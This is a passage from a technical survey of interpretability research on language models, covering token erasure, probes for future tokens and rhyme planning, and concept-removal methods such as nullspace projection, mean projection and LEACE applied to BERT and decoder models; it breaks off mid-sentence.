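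When linear probes read the hidden state at the last token of a name or a multi-token word, their accuracy for the current and preceding tokens drops sharply within the early layers, which doesn't happen at other tokens. Researchers call this token erasure. They found it for the subjects of 5,063 factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", for names in Wikipedia articles, and for about 80,000 multi-token words from the same articles. A second set of probes showed the same pattern in Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large as the first model's.

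The drop is much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the name is a single token, probes recover the token before it almost perfectly. Erasure therefore seems to depend on there being several tokens to combine, not just on the position being part of a name.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. A left-to-right model can usually do this only at the last token. At "Space", for example, the text could still continue with "Needle" or "Station".

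Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that probes fail on names because they saw too few of them in training. A shortage of examples should hurt the first and middle tokens of names as well as the last. Test sequences with names were also about as rare in the probes' training text as those without, with a median count of zero for both. Removing the few common sequences did not change the effect.

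### The erasure score

If erasure marks the places where a model combines tokens, it could reveal which sequences the model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues turned this idea into a score. Let $\delta(t,k)$ be the drop in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at offset $k$, measured from layer 1 to layer 9 (they number the layers from 0). For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

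$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{k=-2}^{-1} s(t,k)\,\delta(t,k)\Big),$$

where $s(t,k)$ is 1 if the target token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. Erasing tokens inside the sequence raises the score, and erasing tokens outside lowers it.

Take "lives in Calgary", where the model splits the name into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The drops here are invented:

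| Probed token | Target | Drop | Counts for "Calgary" as | Counts for "gary" as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| ary | g | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| ary | Cal | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| g | Cal | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| g | in | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Cal | in | 0.1 | −0.1 | not used |
| Cal | lives | 0.0 | 0.0 | not used |

The full name scores 2.8 / 7 = 0.40, while "gary" scores 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 because the erasure of "Cal" now lowers its score. To divide a document into segments, the researchers score every possible sequence, then go through them from highest to lowest, keeping each one that doesn't overlap a sequence they have already kept.

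The method found about 1,800 multi-token sequences for Llama-2-7b in 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. Its recall of the multi-token words and names in the articles was only about 1.6%, partly because it kept only sequences that appeared more than once. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", which may be units for a model whose larger vocabulary already covers many words with single tokens. There is no list of a model's true units to check this against.

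The score also partly measures how the model treats the text before a sequence. In a second set of texts, the highest-scoring two-token sequence was "storm", with 0.72. Only two of the five terms in the formula for two tokens concern targets inside the sequence, so erasure can contribute at most 2 / 5 = 0.40. The rest must come from tokens before "storm" that became easier to read between the two layers.

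### Why erased tokens may still be there

Information about earlier tokens may remain in a hidden state even when the probes fail to recover it. Different texts almost never produce identical hidden states in a left-to-right model, so the vector at "Wars" should still determine that "Star" came before it.

The encoding may have changed. Suppose that by layer 9 the vector contains one direction for the film series *Star Wars*, with no separate part for "Star". The previous token can be worked out from the name, but a linear probe would have to learn that this direction indicates "Star", and learn a similar link for every other name. The probes could hardly have learned these links, because most of the tested sequences never occurred in their training text. The median count of zero therefore makes a change in encoding more plausible, and it also helps to rule out another explanation.

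A suitable test would be to train new probes only on the last tokens of names, with each name appearing in many different sentences. If accuracy recovered in the middle layers, "erasure" would mean that the model had replaced a general code for tokens with a separate code for each name.

"Star" also remains readable from the vector at its own position, and later positions can attend to it there.

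### Reading two or more tokens ahead

The next token is a special case among positive offsets because the model is directly trained to predict it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state also predicts the tokens after that, using GPT-J-6B, a left-to-right model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to support the prediction of "New" at offset 1, but it might also reveal "York" at offset 2 and "City" at offset 3.

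Two of their methods are linear. One map predicts scores for the whole vocabulary directly. The other estimates the final hidden state at the later position and passes it to GPT-J's own output layer. Two further methods transplant the vector into another run of the model:

1. Store the hidden state at "in" after some layer.
2. Run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". At the same layer, replace the hidden state at the prompt's last position with the stored one.
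3. Let the remaining layers finish. If the prediction is "New", the transplant worked for offset 1.
4. Append "New" to the prompt and check whether the model now predicts "York".

The prompt was either one of four fixed phrases or a learned sequence of ten vectors, which the researchers trained to make the predictions match those of the original run. These are the best accuracies over all layers, where a correct answer is GPT-J's own top prediction for the original text:

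| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the final hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

At offset 2, guessing from common word pairs is right 20.1% of the time, and the learned prompt is right more than twice as often. The prompt works best with vectors from around layer 14, in the middle of the network, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode information about later tokens.

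The linear maps get only the one vector, but the learned prompt also receives the real token "New" in step 4 and three real tokens at offset 4, which gives it an advantage. Having more real text to continue from probably explains why the fixed prompt improves with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%. The 48.4% therefore measures what GPT-J can predict from the hidden state and "New" together. Transplanting a vector from an unrelated text into the same learned prompt would show how much the hidden state adds.

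The linear maps give a cleaner measure, and they beat the word-pair baseline by only about nine points at offset 2. Even that lead may not come from separate information about the later token. The coming "New" can be predicted almost perfectly from the vector at "in", so a linear map can predict "York" just because it often follows "New".

All these figures come from positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Such positions are more common in predictable passages, where the token after next is also easier to guess, so accuracy on unselected text would probably be lower. The learned prompt's accuracy at offset 2 was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Accuracy for multi-token names was similar or slightly lower, at 44% for offset 2, so the selection doesn't just favour long names.

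Predicting the next word (offset 1) sometimes requires information about the word after it (offset 2). For example, English uses "a" or "an" depending on the sound that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a linear map of the *Future Lens* kind at the position just before the article. In late layers, the word after the article is among the map's top five guesses in up to about 90% of cases, far more often than in a matched control with random tokens. This top-five score is more lenient than the scores in the table.

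### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a hidden state could come to hold information that helps predict later tokens. With pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this also turns out to help later. The choice between "a" and "an" would be an example of breadcrumbs, because guessing the noun already helps the model predict the article.

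A probe can't distinguish the two, but training can. Imagine that the model had a separate copy $\theta_i$ of its weights for each position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss for the prediction made at position $j$. The gradient that updates the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and only these terms can train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training does not reinforce computing anything there for later use. The increase in its loss over an ordinary model's measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

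The first experiment used a task that requires the model to prepare for later outputs. At each step the model reads a random number $x_n$ and usually repeats it, but with probability $p$ it must instead output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can't easily calculate ten sines at once, but it can easily calculate one at each step and add them up later.

Ordinary models learned to pre-cache the sines. Linear probes could read $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer but not from the input, and after the second layer they could read the earlier sines too. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. Scaled by $p$, the ordinary models' losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic models. Always answering zero gives a scaled loss of 1.26. Ordinary models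 pre-cached even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed.

Natural language gave a different result. The researchers trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading an ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

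Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provide about 94% of the benefit. Preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's next-token loss by only 0.02 (third row).

Larger models seem to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. But these models had already gone through ordinary training, because the dataset of 10 million sequences was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. Myopic training then had to undo some of what they had learned, which may take longer in a larger model, so the training procedure could explain part of the widening gap. On the other hand, the short sequences limit long-range pre-caching, so the experiments could also underestimate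 it.

The GPT-2 result means that high token-probe accuracy at offset 2 or 3 isn't evidence of preparation. Probes on a myopic model would probably also score above the word-pair baseline, because information that narrows down the next token usually narrows down the following ones. Running the same probes on the two models would test this directly.

### Rhymes and planning

Recent work looks for planning in texts where a distant token matters more than usual. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise, in the paper's terms, by writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, by choosing "rabbit" first and then the words that lead to it.

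Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes on Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B to compare ordinary text with couplets. On ordinary text, probe accuracy falls steadily with distance. At offset 8, it is no better than guessing from word frequencies, at any layer of any of the three models.

In couplets, the second line's rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predict it far better than that distance would suggest. They also predict it better than probes at the first few words of the second line, even though those words are closer to it. The advantage over probes at the first word of the second line grows with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

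However, the first line already restricts the possible rhymes. If attention has copied "fright" to the line break, a probe can learn that "night" is a likely rhyme even if the model hasn't yet chosen one. Ma and Rui acknowledge this, so they also replaced the vector at the line break with one from a text that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions then followed the new rhyme. In every other model they tested, the replacement had almost no effect, and the rhyme switched only when they changed the vector at the last word of the first line.

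*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ma and Rui's results, because the paper's definition of planning also includes representations of the rhyme at the end of the first line, where the first rhyming word appears.

The amount of training data may also explain part of Ma and Rui's results on ordinary text. Gemma-3 has 262,208 tokens in its vocabulary and, at this size, 5,376 numbers per vector, so each probe has about 1.4 billion weights. Ma and Rui trained each probe on 1,000 short texts, or roughly 100,000 positions, so it could easily miss a weak signal at offset 8.

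*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained more powerful, nonlinear probes on text from an artificial grammar with only 32 tokens, and gave them the hidden states from all layers and all earlier positions. The paper calls the results inconclusive about long-range planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that predicting a future token is the wrong test for planning, because a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but has nothing to plan.

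Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case is again the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3-14B has active features for "accountant", and switching them off makes "an" less likely. The smallest Qwen-3 models always choose "a", although they can often name the profession once they have the right article. In couplets, the larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, use a representation of the rhyme from the end of the first line. But when Hanna and Ameisen changed that representation, the new words in the second line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models were not preparing the line for the rhyme.

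Hanna and Ameisen also tested the kind of probe result that others had taken as evidence of planning. They gave several models the opening sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. A small nonlinear probe on the hidden states of the last prompt token could often predict which of four animals Llama-3-8B would introduce, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced that token's hidden states with those from a different story, and the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. This position alone therefore didn't determine the animal, but the information may have existed in several places. The original opening was still in the input, so the model could have worked out the animal again from there.

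### Training for more than one token

Developers can also use multi-token prediction, which directly trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. If models with ordinary training encode information about later tokens mostly as a by-product of predicting the next one, multi-token prediction should change what the probes find.

*LightMTP* (2026) tests this with linear probes at offsets 1 to 20. The probes use each model's last hidden state at up to 2 million positions per offset, with the same positions for every model. They recover more about future tokens from all the models trained to predict multiple tokens than from a model with ordinary training, but often less at offset 1. Meta's version of the method, MTP-L, has the largest advantage at offsets 2 to 5 but falls below the ordinary model from offset 12 onwards. LightMTP itself gains less at short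 range but also loses less at offset 1.

The loss at offset 1 is what one would expect from pre-caching, since any room the vector uses for later tokens is unavailable for the next one. But these results come from the last layer, whose hidden state feeds directly into the next-token prediction. Earlier layers might hold more information about later tokens, as they seem to in GPT-J.

The results for distant offsets also suggest that Ma and Rui's limit of eight tokens isn't fundamental. Probes on the ordinary model still score higher than probes on the other models at twelve positions ahead. If the vectors held nothing about a token that far ahead, well-trained probes would rely on word frequencies alone and score the same for every model, so the vectors probably hold some information about it. That information may be only the topic. In a text about dogs, "dog" is more likely at every later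 position, whether or not the model has prepared a sentence that contains it.

### Words that the model might say later

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also concerns later positions, but it doesn't predict which token stands at a particular one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026, mainly with experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the method measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ would change the final hidden states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. It then averages over positions and 1,000 texts:

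$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$ and applying the model's output layer gives a ranking of words that the state tends to make more likely, now or later. Unlike the tuned lens, $J_l$ isn't fitted to match the model's predictions.

Because the average mixes all later positions, a high rank for "rabbit" wouldn't show whether the word is two tokens away or twenty, or whether it will appear at all. In one experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although no fruit appeared in the output. It switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few layers. The paper also reports that leaving the later positions out of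 the average gives qualitatively similar results. The J-lens can therefore find concepts that a model could put into words, but it gives weak evidence about the tokens at any given offset.

### How the pattern differs from that of encoders

In BERT, the input includes the next token, and Brunner and colleagues found that both the next and previous tokens become harder to recover with depth. In Llama-2-7b, the previous token also becomes harder to recover, but the next token becomes easier, because every layer brings the vector closer to a prediction. The nearest equivalent in an encoder is a masked position, where the model also has to infer a token it can't see.

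Erasure at the end of words may occur because the model processes text in one direction. In an encoder, every position can attend to all four pieces of "northeastern", so the model could combine them at the first piece as easily as at the last. If erasure comes from combining tokens, in an encoder it should be spread more evenly over the pieces or fall on whichever piece the model uses to represent the word. Running the same probes on the same words in the paired Ettin models would test this directly.

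## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Suppose that a linear probe recovers "dog" from BERT's hidden state at "is" in "my dog is hairy", and that it beats the controls for guessing and for the probe's own capacity. It is tempting to conclude that BERT relies on this copy of "dog" when it has to restore a masked "hairy". That conclusion rests on a chain of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be false even if the claim above is true |
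|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the token better than its controls do | accuracy on held-out text | |
| The layer encodes the token linearly | the probe's answer changes when an unlikely word replaces the token | the probe reads something that merely accompanies the token, such as the topic |
| Later layers read the directions that encode it | changing those directions changes later hidden states | no later step responds to those directions |
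| The prediction depends on it | removing those directions harms the prediction more than removing others | the model can get the same information elsewhere |

Probing alone supports only the first two claims. In the four-word language described earlier, the last two of a hidden state's four numbers encode the previous word. If every later step gives those two numbers a weight of zero, a probe still identifies "old" perfectly, but the model makes the same prediction after "old dog" and "big dog". Even if later steps use the copy, BERT's prediction may not require it, because the masked position can attend directly to "dog".

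### Properties that the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks where a particular property could not help, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the decision. They built a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

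For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full data. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over each sentence:

| Property | Trained on mixed pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

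Much of the information the probes read came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense was only 63.8% after training on mixed pairs and 63.1% after training on past-tense pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

The past-tense set may include some sentences that aren't in the past tense, because the rules that selected it agreed with the probing labels for only 89% of sentences. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also tested an artificial task, in which networks read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and judged whether they began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a *c* at a random later place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they gave the network's vectors fewer dimensions, the *c* became harder to detect, while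 accuracy on the task stayed about the same.

These were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, and the probes had a hidden layer. The results still show that a network with spare capacity can retain information that its task doesn't require. BERT-base probably has such capacity, since each hidden state has 768 numbers.

### Deleting what linear probes can find

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete the property from the hidden states and see what happens to the output. *Null It Out* introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. *Null It Out* (2020) proceeds as follows:

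1. Train a linear classifier with matrix $W_0$ to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its components along the rows of $W_0$. This classifier now gives every hidden state the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed hidden states. It often still beats guessing, because other directions also carry part of the information.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

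The result is a product of projections, $P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_0)}$, that applies to any hidden state.

A small example shows why this can delete too much. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hidden state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is the label plus normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in $x_1$ and 2 in $x_2$. The best linear classifier gives $x_1$ four times the weight of $x_2$ and is right 87% of the time. After the first projection, a new classifier is still right 65% of the time. The second projection deletes the remaining label information along with everything else in the vector.

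One projection would have been enough. The average vectors of the two classes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and removing the direction between them leaves only $x_1 - x_2$, in which the label cancels out. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method, called mean projection. In its experiments, one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the other information less.

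*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the best constant predictor if and only if the classes' average vectors differ. Equal averages rule out any improvement because the loss is convex, so a predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average vector. If all classes share that vector, the predictor gives them all the same scores there, and a constant predictor could give those scores too.

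Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. $Q$ then projects them onto the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

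In the example with two numbers, mean projection subtracts $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ from both numbers, while LEACE subtracts $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$. The mean squared change is 4.5 for mean projection and 3.6 for LEACE. LEACE changes the numbers less because it gives more weight to the one with less noise.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested which of six properties BERT-base uses to predict words. The properties were a word's grammatical relation, its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse-grained part of speech, its named-entity type, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. The study used nullspace projection to remove a property from the last hidden state, passed the result to BERT's output layer, and measured how often the top prediction was the original word.

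Deleting any information can harm predictions. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. These are the results when BERT had to predict masked words:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
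| Part of speech, fine | 675 | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 240 | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named-entity type | 95 | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Phrase start | 35 | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

With no directions removed, word accuracy was 57.0% on the text used for the first three properties and 57.7% on the text used for the others. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because removing 820 directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves practically nothing.

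The evidence of use is much clearer for the coarse part of speech. Removing it lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by about 2. Accuracy drops mainly for function words. For determiners such as "the", it falls from 82.3% to 16.6%, while for nouns it falls from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". This makes sense if the output layer uses the part of speech to predict whether a function word belongs in the gap.

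### Masked and visible words

Elazar and colleagues ran the same tests with every word visible, so BERT only had to repeat the word at each position. It succeeded 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 61.9% when they removed information about the coarse part of speech, and to 89.7% when they removed random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy.

Masked and visible words differ more when the part of speech is removed in an earlier layer and the remaining layers run as usual. For masked words, the removal does the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, it does the most harm at layer 11, where word accuracy falls 41 points below the random control. Yet a probe can read a visible word's part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, so removing a property doesn't necessarily matter at the layers where it is easy to read.

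These differences matter for token probes because researchers usually train them on visible text. A probe might show that the hidden state at a visible "is" contains "dog", but that is little evidence of how BERT predicts a masked word at that position. To study masked prediction, researchers need to run both the probe and the removal on masked input.

### Does probe accuracy track importance?

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property changed the model's predictions for visible words. They conclude that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property.

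The conclusion is right, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. Always guessing the most common label is right 86.1% of the time for named-entity types and only 11.4% of the time for grammatical relations, so the raw probe accuracies are not comparable. Probe accuracy minus this baseline has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish whether the two are related, and the drops also depend on how many directions the method removed.

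Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model may not use what a probe can read. On visible text, a probe identifies phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from guessing, yet BERT's output layer does just as well without that information. The last layer might still carry it because the middle layers used it. For masked words, removing information about phrase starts has its largest effects at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about phrase ends has its largest effect at layer 6.

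### Damage to other information

Some of the harm from nullspace projection comes from information unrelated to the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments on BERT with less destructive methods. These are their word accuracies on visible text, with the result of equally many random projections in brackets:

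| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Nullspace projection fails the random control for two of the three properties. It needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, while the other two methods needed 41. With LEACE, removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 points instead of 85. The other two methods pass the control every time, so BERT's output seems to depend on something in the directions they remove, but much less than it appeared to from the original numbers.

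The random control is probably too easy for these gentler methods to beat. Twelve random directions out of 768 account on average for under 2% of a hidden state's variation, whereas the directions that separate parts of speech may account for much more. A stricter control would remove random directions that account for the same total variation, or remove another property that a probe reads equally well.

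All three methods also delete whatever correlates with the property. Determiners are more frequent than nouns, for example, so removing the part of speech also removes some information about word frequency. To address this, Elazar and colleagues attach a learned vector for each word's true label to the edited hidden state and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the labels are enough to make up for the loss.

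Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy recovered to nearly 97% after LEACE and mean projection, and to between 87% and 97% after nullspace projection. But 97% is higher than BERT's original 94%. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without any removal. Full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the removal spared all other information, because the extra labels can compensate for losing some of it.

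### Later layers may rebuild what is missing

Removing a property from one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy. When they removed it from a layer in the second half, the loss was 17 to 46 points. For masked words, the loss was larger when the removal came earlier. After removal at layer 2, later probes never exceeded 42%, compared with 32% for guessing.

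A small effect on the output can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the property or that it recovers the property in time. To rule out recovery, *LEACE* removes the property at every layer:

1. Fit the removal on the first layer's input and apply it.
2. Run the layer on the cleaned hidden states.
3. Fit a new removal on the result, apply it, and continue to the next layer.

The order matters because each removal changes the input to later layers. A removal fitted on the unmodified model might miss some of the information in the changed input.

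The paper tested this on left-to-right models. For LLaMA-7B, removing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting each token from its frequency alone would give a loss of 2.90, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over that baseline.

For Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, although predicting from frequencies alone gives a loss of only 2.66 bits. Missing information can't explain a loss above 2.66 bits, since a model with no information about the context could still predict from frequencies. The removal must have produced hidden states that the later layers handle badly. Some of the rise in LLaMA's loss may have the same cause, which makes that result harder to interpret.

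### Nonlinear traces

Linear removal leaves nonlinear information behind. In the earlier example where the label depends on whether two numbers have different signs, both classes have the same average vector, so LEACE would change nothing and a later feed-forward step could still compute the label. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear method from recovering a property without damaging the rest of the vector, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

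Even some linear scores remain informative. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both classes average 0, but if they are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can rank members of one class above members of the other even when the class averages are equal. The guarantee covers only convex losses such as cross-entropy, and training a classifier on such a loss would not produce this threshold.

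These traces matter most when removal has no effect, because the model might still be using what remains. They matter less when removal clearly does more harm than a good control, because the model then evidently depended on something in the deleted directions, even if it could have used other information too.

### Steering with the averages

Researchers can also change a property instead of deleting it. Li and Subramani changed grammatical forms in the same models they had probed for lemmas. To turn "jumped" into an *-ing* form, they subtracted the average hidden state of *-ed* forms from that of *-ing* forms, multiplied the difference by a strength $\lambda$, and added the result to the hidden state at "jumped". In most models, a strength of 5 was enough to change the predicted form in nearly all cases. DeBERTa-v3-large was an exception, as the method suddenly became less effective about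 three quarters of the way through its layers.

However, the predictions came from the linear probe and not from the language model. Adding the difference changes the probe's preference for *-ing* over *-ed* by

$$\lambda\,(w_{\text{ing}} - w_{\text{ed}}) \cdot (\mu_{\text{ing}} - \mu_{\text{ed}}),$$

where $w$ stands for a row of the probe's matrix and $\mu$ for an average hidden state. The product of the two differences is positive for any probe that scores *-ing* forms higher, on average, than *-ed* forms. A large enough $\lambda$ will therefore always change the probe's answer, whether or not any later layer reads that direction.

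Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the probe, not in the model's output. To test whether a model uses the direction, one could mask "is" in "my dog is hairy", shift the vector at "dog" from singular to plural, and check whether BERT now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The strength of the shift should stay close to 1, because larger values push the vector past the average plural noun into a region where BERT's vectors may rarely fall.

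### How much of a vector a property explains

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues predicts hidden states from features of the text. It measures how well those features account for the hidden states, not how accurately a probe can read the features or whether the model uses them. They applied it to BERT with a fixed vector for each word and grammatical features such as part of speech and depth in the sentence tree. Leaving out either group made the predictions worse at every layer, and leaving out the word vectors had the larger effect. BERT's hidden states therefore contain grammatical information that these word vectors can't account for. Results were similar for RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

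The clearest contrast with ordinary probes comes from a speech model that the researchers trained to recognise speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than chance. But leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference, because speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation.

A feature's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it. In a test on another speech model, reducing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Words may therefore rank above grammar in BERT partly because more numbers describe them.

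A large contribution also isn't evidence that the model uses it, as Shen and colleagues point out. A later layer can weight a small component heavily and a large one not at all. A neighbouring token often makes up only a small share of a hidden state, so the encoding probe could show that its copy is faint, but BERT might still depend on that copy.

### Transplants

Replacing a hidden state with one from another text tests whether the model's output changes to match what a probe reads. It may not, as in Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment.

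A successful transplant doesn't by itself show that the model uses what the probe reads, because it replaces the whole vector. If moving the hidden state at "is" from "my cat is" into "my dog is" changes BERT's prediction, the cause could be the copy of "cat" in that state or any other difference between the two vectors. A narrower test would exchange only the component in the directions that the probe reads.

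Training the same architecture on shuffled text would be another useful control. Shuffling tokens within each text would keep the topic but destroy the order, while shuffling them across all texts would keep only token frequencies. If a probe recovers neighbouring tokens equally well from both of these models and the one trained on real text, attention probably copies neighbours even when they don't help prediction. If transplants affect the output only in the model trained on real text, that model has learned to use something that the others do not.

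### Removing a neighbouring token's identity

*LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, such as the identity of a neighbouring token. The main obstacle is the number of labels, because LEACE removes up to $K - 1$ directions for $K$ labels. If thousands of tokens can come before the probed one, the average hidden states for each preceding token will probably differ in all 768 dimensions of BERT-base. LEACE would then replace every hidden state with the overall average, so the experiment would show only that BERT needs the information in its hidden states.

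The test therefore needs a small set of neighbours. With 30 nouns, as in Klafka and Ettinger's identity test, LEACE removes at most 29 directions. For the copy of "dog" at "is", an experiment could run as follows:

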